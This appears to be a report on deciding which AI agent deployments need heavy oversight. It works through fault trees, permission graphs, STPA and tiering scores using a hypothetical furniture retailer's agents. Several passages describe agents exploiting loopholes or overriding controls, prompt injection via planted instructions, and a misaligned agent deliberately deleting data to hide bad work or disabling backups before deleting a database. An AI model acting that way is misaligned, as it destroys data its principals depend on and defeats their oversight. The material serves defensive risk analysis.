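A company normally can't overstate an account by more than the recorded amount, which helps an auditor decide which small branches to leave out. Many harms have no such limit. If the pharmacy's catalogue lists a tablet wrongly and the pharmacy dispenses it 40 times a day, patients will receive 80 wrong doses if staff notice the error after two days and 840 if they notice after three weeks.

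Without a limit, the hospital cannot safely exclude a deployment just because its ordinary work is small in scale. Similarly, an auditor cannot dismiss an account just because its balance is small if that balance may be understated.

An organisation can sometimes cap the harm an agent can do. Uniqus Consultech suggests a short list of limits that software enforces and project teams cannot relax, such as a maximum payment. If an agent can make hundreds of payments, the total needs a limit too. Even then, a fault in a component shared by 20 agents, each limited to $400,000 a day, could lose $8 million in a day. A cap is also a safeguard, so an organisation that uses one to exclude a deployment from heavy oversight has to test it. Some harms cannot be capped. For example, once someone has published a patient's record, the hospital cannot limit how many people copy it.

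### Agents can find new means

Benchmarking lets auditors reuse an earlier test of an automated control. It works because companies normally change programs through managed releases that leave records. Benchmarking is less reliable for agents because their behaviour can change in less visible ways. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, reviewers' corrections may alter the agent's memory, or another team may reorganise the data it reads.

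Companies can adjust for some of this. They can keep using the same version of the model where the supplier allows it, or regularly give the agent the same test cases and compare its answers with earlier ones. Uniqus cautions that a changed answer is a reason to investigate but does not prove what changed or when. COSO wants companies to reassess the risk before a change takes effect, which they can do only if they learn of the change in time.

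An agent can also behave differently when its software hasn't changed. KPMG warns that agents trying to complete a task efficiently may exploit loopholes or override controls. This weakens the step that connects safety claims to agents. An auditor who follows one order through the billing program learns much about how the program will handle the next, but an agent that meets an obstacle may take a route it has never been seen to take. So the hospital should examine everything an agent's permissions allow, not only its usual steps, including what it could get other agents or people to do. This will include some agents that would never cause harm, and may still miss routes that the hospital doesn't know are open.

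### Some harms cannot be undone

Auditors usually examine a year that is over or nearly over. If they find a serious error, the company can correct the accounts, although investors may already have lost money. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors judge a company's controls as of a particular date. If the company replaces a faulty control before that date, and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor need not test the old one to give an opinion on the company's controls. In a hospital, a fault that lasted from March to June matters even if staff fixed it by December, because a patient may have died in April.

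This difference makes the auditors' timing for scoping less suitable and tests after the event less useful. One simple adjustment is for the hospital to scope each agent before it goes into use, and again whenever its permissions, data or model change. Uniqus also suggests first running an agent alongside the existing process without letting its output take effect. Deloitte recommends continuous monitoring instead of occasional tests, as do Acciarri and Sullivan, but monitoring can't protect a patient if it detects a fatal dose only after the patient has taken it.

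For such actions, the safeguard has to work before the harm happens. Uniqus gives the example of a company holding changes to a supplier's bank details until someone has independently verified them, before the next payments go out. The hospital could do the same with changes to its medicine catalogue, keeping the old entry in use until a pharmacist has compared the new one with the packet. Some actions leave no time for this delay. An agent that adjusts a drip during an emergency may have to act within seconds, so the hospital would have to restrict what the agent can do or not use it for that task.

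## How is a path from an agent to serious harm traced?

A harm path is a chain of steps by which a deployment's actions could lead to a named serious outcome. Engineers have traced such chains in aircraft, missiles and power stations since the 1960s, and computer security specialists later developed their own methods. Four techniques suit AI agents: fault trees, attack graphs, bow-tie diagrams and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). They require different information and reveal different paths, and these differences are easiest to see when all four are applied to one company.

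The company is a hypothetical furniture retailer with sales of $600 million a year. Its managers have named two outcomes that must not happen. One is the permanent loss of the customer database together with its backups, and the other is unauthorised payments of more than $10 million in total. The retailer has six agents, which do the following work:

- pay refunds
- write code in a test environment, a copy of the company's software that no customer uses
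- answer customers' messages
- order goods from suppliers
- schedule backups
- draft letters for the personnel department

### Working backwards with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and branches down into its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide written for NASA, advises analysts to "think small" and list only the immediate causes at each step. For example, if no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The real cause may be a burst water main, but an analyst who jumps straight to it will overlook the valves in between.

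Gates join causes to effects. An AND gate means the effect happens only if all the causes do, and an OR gate means any one cause is enough. The retailer's tree for losing the database begins with an AND gate, because the live database must be lost and the backups must be unusable. The tree for unauthorised payments begins with an OR gate, because the money could leave as refunds or as payments to suppliers.

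The handbook also has a "No Miracles Rule". If a part would pass a fault along by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally. The retailer's payment system sends money to whatever bank account the supplier register lists. If an agent enters the wrong account for a supplier owed $12 million, the analyst can't assume that a breakdown in the payment system will stop the payment.

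A fault tree's most useful product is its list of minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. So far, the database tree has one minimal cut set, which contains two events, the loss of the live data and the lack of a usable backup. Stamatelatos and colleagues pay particular attention to sets with only one event, since these are often a system's weak points.

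An analyst can draw the tree without probabilities, but needs a precise top event and a good knowledge of how the system works. The handbook reports that a surprising number of analyses went wrong because the analyst had defined the top event badly. If the retailer had written "loss of the customer database" without mentioning the backups, the tree would have included every agent that could do damage the company could fix in an afternoon by restoring files.

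Analysts usually include human errors of omission in a fault tree, such as failing to follow a procedure, but leave out errors of commission, in which somebody does something inappropriate. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that the possible errors of commission are hard to bound and their probabilities are hard to estimate. This gap matters more for agents than for valves, because an action nobody asked for is one of the main worries with an agent. An agent's permissions do provide some bounds, since it cannot delete a database it has no way to reach.

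### Following permissions forwards

Agents act through credentials, such as passwords, keys and accounts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a single agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud servers and payment systems at once. To find out what an agent can reach, an analyst lists its credentials and everything they open, adds any further credentials found there, and repeats until nothing new turns up. Security researchers call the result the agent's blast radius. One definition, described in *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, is all the resources that a user or program can access in a graph of permissions.

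The retailer's coding agent has a test account, which gives it access to the test environment and a shared project folder. A script in that folder, which an engineer wrote two years ago to move some files, contains the storage key, a credential for the servers that hold the live customer database and its backups. The search ends there, having shown that an agent that supposedly works only on test software can, in three steps, reach every customer record the company owns.

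A review of the test account alone would show only that it can read a project folder. *SkyEye* (2025), which deals with permissions in Amazon's cloud service, criticises existing tools for examining each identity separately. Such tools miss chains that pass through several identities and wrongly report no danger. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) describes similar chains of roles, which are sets of permissions that an account can take on. Someone with few privileges may move from role to role until they reach a valuable system. But a complete map of accounts and roles would still not include the retailer's script, because the link is a line of text in a file, so the retailer also has to search its files for credentials.

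Here is the whole graph, from agent to credential to system to outcome:

```
Refund agent → refund account → payment system → PAYMENTS
Support agent → support account → refund agent → payment system → PAYMENTS
Support agent → support account → live customer records → DATABASE LOSS (if backups fail too)
Procurement agent → procurement account → supplier bank details → payment system → PAYMENTS
Backup agent → storage key → live database and backups → DATABASE LOSS
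Coding agent → test account → project folder → storage key → live database and backups → DATABASE LOSS
Drafting agent → document account → personnel letters → neither outcome
```

The support agent appears twice because it can delete customer records and can ask the refund agent to pay someone. It can delete records because customers sometimes ask the retailer to erase their data. The drafting agent could put the wrong salary in a letter, but a staff member enters salaries into the payroll system, and one employee's pay would be far less than $10 million.

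A permission graph shows what credentials allow, while an attack graph also shows what an intruder could gain by exploiting weaknesses. According to *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025), the analyst has to supply a list of devices and software, a list of weaknesses and a starting state. The list of weaknesses includes the conditions an intruder needs to exploit each one and the new conditions that result. A program then works out the possible sequences of exploits.

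If each point in the graph stands for a complete state of the network, the graph soon becomes too large to manage. Just 20 weaknesses, each either exploited or not, give more than a million possible states. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting each point stand for a single fact, such as "the intruder controls the support agent". A rule adds a new fact when all of its conditions hold, which makes it equivalent to an AND gate. Several rules that lead to the same fact are equivalent to an OR gate. The software builds something very like a fault tree, but from a description of the system instead of from what an analyst can imagine.

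ATAG adapts an existing attack-graph program to groups of AI agents. The user describes the agents, their tools, the links between them and their contacts with the outside world, and the program adds known weaknesses of the agents' language models. Gandhi and colleagues carried out attacks on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, then used ATAG to graph them. The graphs showed paths of several steps that ended in leaked data or misleading information. Because ATAG was tested only on attacks the researchers had already carried out, the trial shows that it can represent known attacks but not how many unknown ones it would miss.

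A simpler map records only which agents use one another's output. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that banks keep such a map of their agents, so that when one agent fails a check, software can block every agent downstream. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked six others. The retailer's map would include the link from the support agent to the refund agent but leave out the coding agent's path, because the method relies on teams to declare what their agents depend on, and nobody would think to declare an old script.

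### Listing the minimal cut sets

The retailer can now put its agents into the two fault trees. A week's orders come to about $11.5 million, so an agent that wrongly refunded them all would cause a loss above the $10 million threshold.

| Outcome | Minimal cut set | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of database and backups | The backup agent deletes both with the storage key | 1 |
| Loss of database and backups | The storage key is in the project folder, and the coding agent uses it to delete both | 2 |
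| Loss of database and backups | The support agent deletes the customer records, and the backup agent has left no usable backup | 2 |
| Unauthorised payments | The refund agent refunds a week's orders | 1 |
| Unauthorised payments | The support agent sends the refund agent false requests for a week's orders | 1 |
| Unauthorised payments | The procurement agent changes the bank details of a supplier owed $12 million | 1 |

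The coding agent's set has two events, but one has already happened, so the agent needs to do only one thing. A full list would also include combinations of an agent and some other cause, such as a fire that destroys the live database after the backup agent has stopped making copies.

The table leaves out safeguards. Suppose the payment system limits refunds to $200,000 a day, so refunding $10 million would take 50 days. An analyst could add the limit's failure as another event, giving the refund agent's set two events instead of one. But scoping depends on inherent risk, so the refund agent stays on a path despite the limit.

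Fault trees also have trouble with amounts, because each event in them either happens or does not. For example, $6 million in wrong refunds and $5 million in misdirected supplier payments would cross the threshold together but not separately. The analyst has to add that combination to the list by hand.

### How a shared credential changes the odds

If causes are unrelated, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate with two causes, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts their product, as *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains. When the probabilities are small, adding them is close enough. If the three payment sets were unrelated and each had a 1% chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one would be 2.97%, close to the 3% that addition gives.

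Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that something deletes the retailer's live database, and a 1% chance that the backups fail. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if one credential controls both the database and the backups, and whatever deletes the database also deletes the backups, the chance is about 1 in 100. That is a hundred times greater, although neither the deletion nor the backup failure has become more likely.

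Partial sharing also has a large effect. Suppose one deletion in ten is made with the storage key, and the other nine with accounts that cannot access the backups. The chance of losing everything is then 0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 11 in 10,000. The storage key accounts for more than nine-tenths of that risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a similar example with three spare parts that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, that chance rises to one in 100,000.

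The figure of 1 in 10,000 is rough. It counts any year in which both events happen, even if they are months apart. If staff repair broken backups within a week, a deletion would have to happen in that same week, and the chance drops to about 1 in 500,000. If nobody tests the backups, a fault could last for years, and the chance would be higher than 1 in 10,000.

No retailer has good data for any of these percentages. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that such calculations do not suit software or people, because neither fails at random the way a worn part does. The calculation is still useful for comparing two arrangements of the same system. To decide which agents are on a path, the retailer needs only the cut sets and a note of what their events have in common, such as credentials or models.

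### Removing the forgotten key

To take the coding agent off its path, the retailer has to cancel the storage key and issue a new one. Deleting the old script would not be enough, since the key may survive in earlier versions of the file or in copies. Once the key is cancelled, the coding agent cannot reach either the live database or the backups, and its cut set disappears. Its model, instructions and daily work stay the same.

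The retailer can do better by issuing separate credentials for the live database and the backups, and giving the backup agent only the backup credential. That agent can then no longer cause the loss by itself. Only one of the three cut sets for the database remains, and it needs both the support agent and the backup agent.

Finding the fewest changes that break every path is easy with three cut sets but hard in a large network. Sheyner and Wing note in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method finds the exact answer quickly in every large case. They instead use standard methods that find a good approximate answer. Fault-tree analysts use a related idea called a path set, a group of events whose absence guarantees that the top event will not happen. Written as statements, such as "No agent except the backup agent can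 delete backups", a path set is much like the list of safety claims a hospital or retailer might have started from.

### Putting safeguards on a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram has a single event in the middle, such as the deletion of the live database. Lines connect it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst marks the existing safeguards on these lines, with those meant to prevent the event on the left and those meant to limit the damage on the right.

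On the left of the retailer's diagram, a line from the support agent might include a rule that the agent may delete no more than 50 records a day. The backups are on the right. If they work, the retailer loses some sales while it restores the data; otherwise it loses the database.

A bow-tie diagram quickly shows managers which lines have no safeguard. It can also mislead them, because safeguards drawn in different places look independent even when they aren't. The login controls on the retailer's storage servers would appear on the left and its backups on the right, yet anyone with the old storage key could get past both. One remedy is to list beside each safeguard the credentials, models and people it depends on, then look for repeats.

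In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) arranges much larger risks in a similar order, from hazard to event to consequence, and draws the steps between them as a flowchart. Chin treats a model's capabilities as the hazard when they can be used for good or ill. The retailer could think of the power to delete customer records in the same way. The retailer needs that power to meet customers' requests, so it cannot remove the power from everyone.

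### Paths on which nothing breaks

Some accidents happen although every part does what its designers intended, so searching for a broken part would not reveal the cause. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target. The software was designed to substitute a missile in a better position, so it fired a live one.

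STPA is a method for finding such accidents in advance. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The analyst then draws a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. Next, the analyst examines each command, or control action, for ways it could be unsafe. Finally, the analyst works out why that might happen, for example because a controller has the wrong information. The method needs a good account of everyone's responsibilities, commands and feedback, but not failure rates.

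Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the retailer's backup agent, they give these examples:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not delete old backups, so the storage fills up and new backups fail |
| Given in the wrong circumstances | The agent deletes old backups when the newer ones contain damaged data |
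| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the last good backup before checking that the new one is complete |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops copying the database halfway through |

The retailer's fault tree left out a path in which the backup agent deletes old backups when the newer ones are damaged. Suppose the support agent starts mixing up customers' records, and nobody notices for five weeks. Each night the backup agent copies the damaged database and, following its instructions, deletes any copy more than 30 days old. By the time staff discover the problem, no good copy is left. The support agent can therefore cause the loss even when the backup agent, the servers and the credentials all work as intended, and separate credentials would not prevent it. The retailer has to add a one-event cut set to its list.

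People belong in the control structure too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a similar checklist to data scientists who modify language models that call other software. At the retailer, the person who tells the backup agent to keep copies for only 30 days controls that agent, and a hurried decision to save money on storage would put the database at greater risk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced AI models and lists eight hazards. One is that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This could happen at the retailer when a supplier upgrades the model behind an agent.

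In STPA, an unsafe action stays on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail or be inadequate. This matches the auditors' rule on inherent risk, though engineers arrived at it separately.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson devised the theory behind STPA, so the claim deserves some caution. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also favours STPA, but it describes such methods as labour-intensive and identifies cost as the main limit on wider use. A company with six agents can examine every control action, but one with thousands would probably have to use permissions to narrow the list first, and reserve STPA for the agents and people closest to the named outcomes.

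### Error, manipulation and misaligned aims

The retailer's graph shows what its agents could do but not why they would do it. An agent might make a mistake, an outsider might manipulate it, or it might be misaligned, pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people it works for. Chin cites a similar division of AI risks into mistakes, misuse and misalignment, plus structural risks, which arise from interactions among many systems and organisations.

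The coding agent could follow its path for any of these reasons. It might be told to clear out old test data, find that its account lacks permission, come across the storage key, assume the key belongs to the test servers, and delete the wrong files. An outsider might plant misleading instructions in public software that the agent reads. Or the agent might delete the data on purpose, perhaps to hide earlier bad work.

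To manipulate an agent, an outsider must be able to reach it. The support agent reads customers' messages and the procurement agent reads suppliers' documents, so outsiders can reach both directly. The backup agent reads only the company's own schedules and logs, so an outsider would have to reach it through another system. ATAG's users must therefore say which agents have outside contacts. Mistakes and misaligned aims, however, can begin in any agent.

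How much protection an AND gate gives also depends on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. Two unrelated mistakes seldom coincide, so requiring both a deletion and a backup failure makes an accidental loss much less likely. But an outsider who wanted to destroy the data could disable the backups, wait, and then delete the live database. A misaligned agent with access to both could do the same. Multiplying the probabilities of the two events would then be a mistake, because both are part of the same plan. If several agents ran on the same misaligned model, even separate credentials might give less protection than they seem to.

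Nobody has reliable figures for how often agents would act on misaligned aims, but scoping by permissions does not require them. The difference between a mistake and a misaligned act matters more when the retailer chooses safeguards. A warning that "this is the live database" might prevent a mistake, but it would not stop a misaligned agent that already knew.

### When to stop tracing

An analyst can trace almost any path further back. The support agent might delete records because of a model update, which the supplier might have released too early under pressure from a competitor. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more fault trees go too deep than not deep enough. A valve, for example, has over a hundred parts, but listing them all makes the tree harder to understand, and there is rarely any data on them. They advise going deep enough to show what the events depend on, but no deeper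 than the data and the purpose of the analysis justify.

When scoping, an analyst can stop once further detail would not change which deployments are on a path. The retailer can include the support agent without knowing why it might delete records, though it will want to know when it designs safeguards. But it cannot stop at "someone uses the storage key", because the analyst finds the coding agent only by asking who could obtain the key. The analyst therefore needs to trace each credential to every agent, person and file that has it.

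The analyst keeps tracing the path even when it reaches a safeguard or the next step seems unlikely, but sometimes has to stop for lack of information. The retailer, for instance, may not know which employees of its cloud supplier can delete customers' storage. In a fault tree, the analyst marks an undeveloped event with a diamond so that later readers know the path may continue.

Before finishing, the analyst should also trace forwards from the agents. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend combining both directions, because working backwards keeps attention on the outcome and working forwards helps to catch paths the analyst missed. At the retailer, the analyst would list everything that can be reached by each agent the fault trees left out, such as the drafting agent. If neither outcome follows, the analyst can stop until somebody adds an agent, changes a permission or saves another key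 in a file.

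## Where should the line between heavy and light oversight be drawn?

Tracing shows which deployments could cause a serious outcome, but a large organisation may find hundreds of them. Some could cause it in a single step, others only through a long and unlikely chain of events. Organisations therefore usually sort deployments into tiers, each with its own level of supervision. They can sort by the severity of the worst outcome, by probability multiplied by severity, or by a score that combines several features of an agent.

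An agent's tier makes a large difference to how it is tested and monitored. Under the scheme that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose for banks, an agent in the strictest tier has to withstand hostile instructions in tests and supply at least 500 samples of its written reasoning before it goes into use. An agent in the lightest tier needs only a check on the general pattern of its outputs. Once agents are in use, software checks for changes to their instructions on every run in the strictest tier, but only once a week in the lightest.

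### Severity alone

Under the simplest rule, an organisation considers only how bad the worst outcome would be, not how likely it is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents, uses four tiers defined this way.

| Tier | Consequence of failure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare, critical infrastructure, legal systems |
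| High | Significant but recoverable harm | Releasing code, personnel work, managing financial accounts |
| Moderate | Limited harm | Writing content, research assistance, scheduling |
| Low | Errors that are easy to check | Finding information, drafting that a person reviews |

The main advantage of this rule is that it doesn't require an estimate of probability, and organisations rarely have a good one. It also fits the auditors' practice of starting from inherent risk. People who trace the same path may disagree about whether an agent would ever follow it, but they will usually agree about whether the resulting damage would be permanent.

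The examples are less reliable than the rule because they describe kinds of work. Scheduling is in the moderate tier, even though the hospital's scheduling agent could cancel cancer patients' scans. A bad code release is recoverable only if the backups survive. Drafting is in the low tier because a person reviews it, but this assumes the review works before anyone has tested it. An organisation can avoid these mistakes by rating the outcome at the end of each traced path instead of the agent's job.

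A harder problem is that the top tier can become very large. Almost any agent that can run commands on a company's network could destroy something irreplaceable, given a long enough chain of events. If 600 of a company's 1,000 agents end up in the top tier, its reviewers will soon approve requests without reading them. Auditors avoid this by requiring a "reasonable possibility" of a material misstatement, which takes some account of probability.

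### Probability times severity

The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size, which gives the average loss over many years. Allocating oversight by expected loss appeals to organisations with limited budgets because it directs oversight to where it should prevent the most loss.

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults by the share of the debt the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of sending the wrong letter to all of a company's 40,000 customers, and each wrong letter costs $5 to correct. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 × 40,000, or $4,000 a year, so heavy oversight at $20,000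 a year would cost more than it saved.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, combine severity, probability and exposure to sort the problems that monitoring software finds in an agent's work. They take their four severity levels from a US military safety standard, and people investigate only problems in the top two. In a test with 220 runs of an auditing agent on invented documents, this left people with 243 findings to investigate and software with 10,210 to track, a 43-fold reduction in human work. However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones. Boston and colleagues think defects in the early-stage system hid the errors. The test therefore shows how much work a tiering rule can save, but gives little evidence of whether people received the findings that mattered.

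Expected loss is a sensible guide when losses happen often enough to count, but it is fragile when they are rare and very large. Suppose heavy oversight costs $20,000 a year and would entirely prevent a $200 million loss. Oversight pays for itself if the yearly probability of that loss is above 20,000 ÷ 200,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. An analyst who estimates the probability at 1 in 5,000 gets an expected loss of $40,000 a year and puts the agent under heavy oversight. Another who estimates it at 1 in 50,000 gets $4,000 a year and puts the agent under light oversight.

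Experience will not settle their disagreement. If the yearly probability of an incident is *p* per agent, the chance of seeing none in *n* agent-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5% only after about 30,000 agent-years, so a company would need that long a record without an incident to be reasonably confident that the true probability was lower. With 28 agents, that would take more than a thousand years, and the agents would have to stay the same throughout.

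The analysts could instead calculate the probability from a fault tree, but the tree may be wrong. Suppose the calculation gives 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts have overlooked something, such as a shared credential, that would raise the true figure to 1 in 10. The overall probability is then about 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is mistaken, so a strict cut-off would mostly reward analysts for being confident in their analysis.

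An average also doesn't show how much damage a single large loss would do. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $200 million has the same expected loss as a certain cost of $20,000 a year. Most companies could pay $20,000 a year indefinitely, but losing $200 million might bankrupt them. If the harm is a death, savings in other years can't make up for it.

Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the US Federal Reserve system, argue that irreversible harm also changes which safeguards are worth having. They prove that neither detecting such harm nor trying to reverse it can substitute for preventing it, however much an organisation spends. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action, so it would not apply if, for example, a company delayed a change of bank details until someone had checked it.

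Multiplying probability by severity works well for recurring losses that money can repair, such as refund errors and misdirected letters. It is a poor way to decide that a deployment can go without oversight when a path leads to an outcome above the harm threshold.

### Working through a score

Narayanan and Nagaraj's score combines potential harm, autonomy and the agent's tools:

R = 0.6(I × A) + 0.4T

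I, for impact, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest financial or operational harm a wrong output could do. A, for autonomy, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T adds up the agent's tools, with more weight for those whose effects are hard to reverse:

| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads external data | 1.0 |
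| Makes reversible changes, such as writing to a test database | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as sending a bank transfer | 5.0 |

T cannot exceed 20, however many tools the agent has. Without this limit, an agent with a long list of harmless tools could look dangerous. One of the invented agents in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation searches a bank's logs and documents with 60 read-only tools. It scores 9.2 under the formula, but would score 32, close to the top tier, if the raw tool total were added to I × A.

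The highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring below 15.2 (40% of the maximum) go in the lightest tier, and those scoring 28.5 (75%) or above go in the strictest.

Suppose a coding agent works in a test environment with eight tools that make reversible changes. Its T is 8 × 2.5, or 20. Its manager thinks the worst it could do is spoil some test data, so I is 2. Staff review only unusual cases, so A is 4. The table shows its score in four situations.

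| Circumstances | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent seems able to affect only test data | 2 | 4 | 20 | 12.8 | Lightest |
| Tracing shows that it can delete production data | 9 | 4 | 20 | 29.6 | Strictest |
| It can delete production data but has only six tools | 9 | 4 | 15 | 27.6 | Middle |
| It can delete production data, and a person approves every action | 9 | 1 | 20 | 13.4 | Lightest |

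The agent moves from the lightest tier in the first row to the strictest in the second only because the estimate of I changed. Its tools, model and instructions are the same. T doesn't reveal the danger because it counts declared tools, and nobody declares a forgotten key like the one the furniture retailer's coding agent could reach. The score is only as reliable as the trace used to estimate I, and the formula produces a precise-looking 12.8 even if nobody has done the tracing.

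The manager responsible for an agent sets I, and the bank's chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. Under the scheme's guidance, agents that only retrieve information get a 1. That could be far too low for an agent that searches all of a bank's logs, since logs sometimes contain passwords.

In the third row, removing two harmless tools moves the agent down a tier, even though it can do the same damage as before. The effect is small and matters only near a cut-off.

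The last row is more worrying because requiring human approval of each action moves an agent that can destroy production data from the strictest tier to the lightest, even though most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Narayanan and Nagaraj call R an inherent risk score, but it includes A, which measures human supervision, a safeguard. An organisation could correct this by setting A to 5 for every agent when assigning tiers. The coding agent with access to production data would then score 35, and one that really could affect only test data would score 14 and stay in the lightest tier.

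Multiplying I by A also gives the same product, 10, to a fully independent agent capable of minor harm (I = 2, A = 5) and a closely supervised agent capable of the worst harm (I = 10, A = 1). Nothing shows that these two agents are equally dangerous. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the cap on T for their simulation and say a real user would have to calibrate it. Their evidence comes from invented agents, so nobody yet knows whether high scores correlate with actual losses.

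Scores are still useful to an organisation with thousands of agents, because different departments can apply the same formula and software can recalculate the score whenever someone changes an agent's permissions. The organisation can reasonably use scores to choose which dangerous agents to test first, but it should not use them to override a traced path to a serious outcome.

### Adding up small risks

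All these rules judge deployments one at a time, so they can miss a risk that is serious only in total. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents under light oversight, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. The chance that none of them causes one that year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the company has about a 63% chance of at least one serious incident and about a 26% chance of two or more.

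To reduce the chance of any incident to 5%, the company would have to reduce each agent's chance to about 1 in 19,500. With the 150,000 agents in Gartner's forecast, the limit would be about 1 in 2.9 million, which nobody could measure. Calling each agent's risk negligible is therefore a weak argument when there are many agents.

The result also depends on the agents failing independently. Suppose instead that the whole 0.1% comes from one shared component, such as a model, whose failure takes down all 1,000 agents. The chance of an incident in any year drops from 63% to 0.1%, but the incident is a thousand times larger. If each agent's failure costs $1 million, the average loss is $1 million a year in both cases. With independent failures, the yearly total would exceed $5 million less than once in a thousand years. With the shared component, the company would lose $1 billion in a year when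 the component failed and nothing in other years.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this. When agents depend on the same model, adding more agents cannot dilute the losses in the worst cases below a certain floor. They conclude that monitoring cannot lower that floor, but limiting dependence on any single model in advance can. Their figures are illustrative, and they leave open how large the effect is in real organisations.

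An organisation can test for failures that affect many agents at once without knowing any probabilities. For each shared component, it assumes that every agent relying on the component goes wrong on the same day, and adds up the harm. If the total crosses the harm threshold, the component needs heavy oversight, even if no individual agent does. Testing one model update thoroughly will usually cost much less than monitoring a thousand agents.

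A deployment should be under heavy oversight if a traced path connects it to a harm above the threshold, even if the path looks unlikely. An organisation that finds too many deployments in this category can remove permissions until fewer qualify. That makes the deployments safer, whereas raising the probability required for heavy oversight would only reclassify them.

### The European Union's list

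Lawmakers cannot trace the permissions of every company's agents, so they draw the line mainly by what an AI system is for. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats a system as high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety laws already cover, such as a medical device, or if it is for a use that the Act lists in an annex. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of fields in the annex. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

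Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns or departures from patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
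- prepare for an assessment that falls under the list

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. For any other system, the supplier decides whether the exemption applies and must document the reasons before putting the system on the market.

The exemption keeps a spelling checker for job advertisements from facing the same rules as software that rejects applicants. But a system with a narrow task can still do serious harm. The Act's preamble lists detecting duplicates among many applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. If such a system wrongly treats two people with the same name as one, somebody's application may disappear before any official sees it. A supplier would notice this risk by tracing what happens to a file after the system marks it as a duplicate, but could easily miss it by looking only at the task.

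The list also leaves out many agents that a company should worry about. Software maintenance is not a listed use, so an ordinary coding agent would not be high-risk under the annex even if it could erase a company's customer database. The omission is partly deliberate, since the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, and a company can look after its own property. A deployment that is not high-risk under the Act may therefore still need heavy oversight.

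The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that this law came into force on 27 July. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission had wanted the dates to depend on how ready the supporting measures were, but A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text sets fixed dates.

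Suppliers therefore have another year to decide which side of the line they are on. The Commission has published draft classification guidelines to help them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Until the rules apply, there will be little evidence of how suppliers use the exemption.

### The US government's "high-impact" test

In an April 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies, set a test for the AI those agencies use. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These effects include those on civil rights, health, critical infrastructure and access to jobs, housing or government services.

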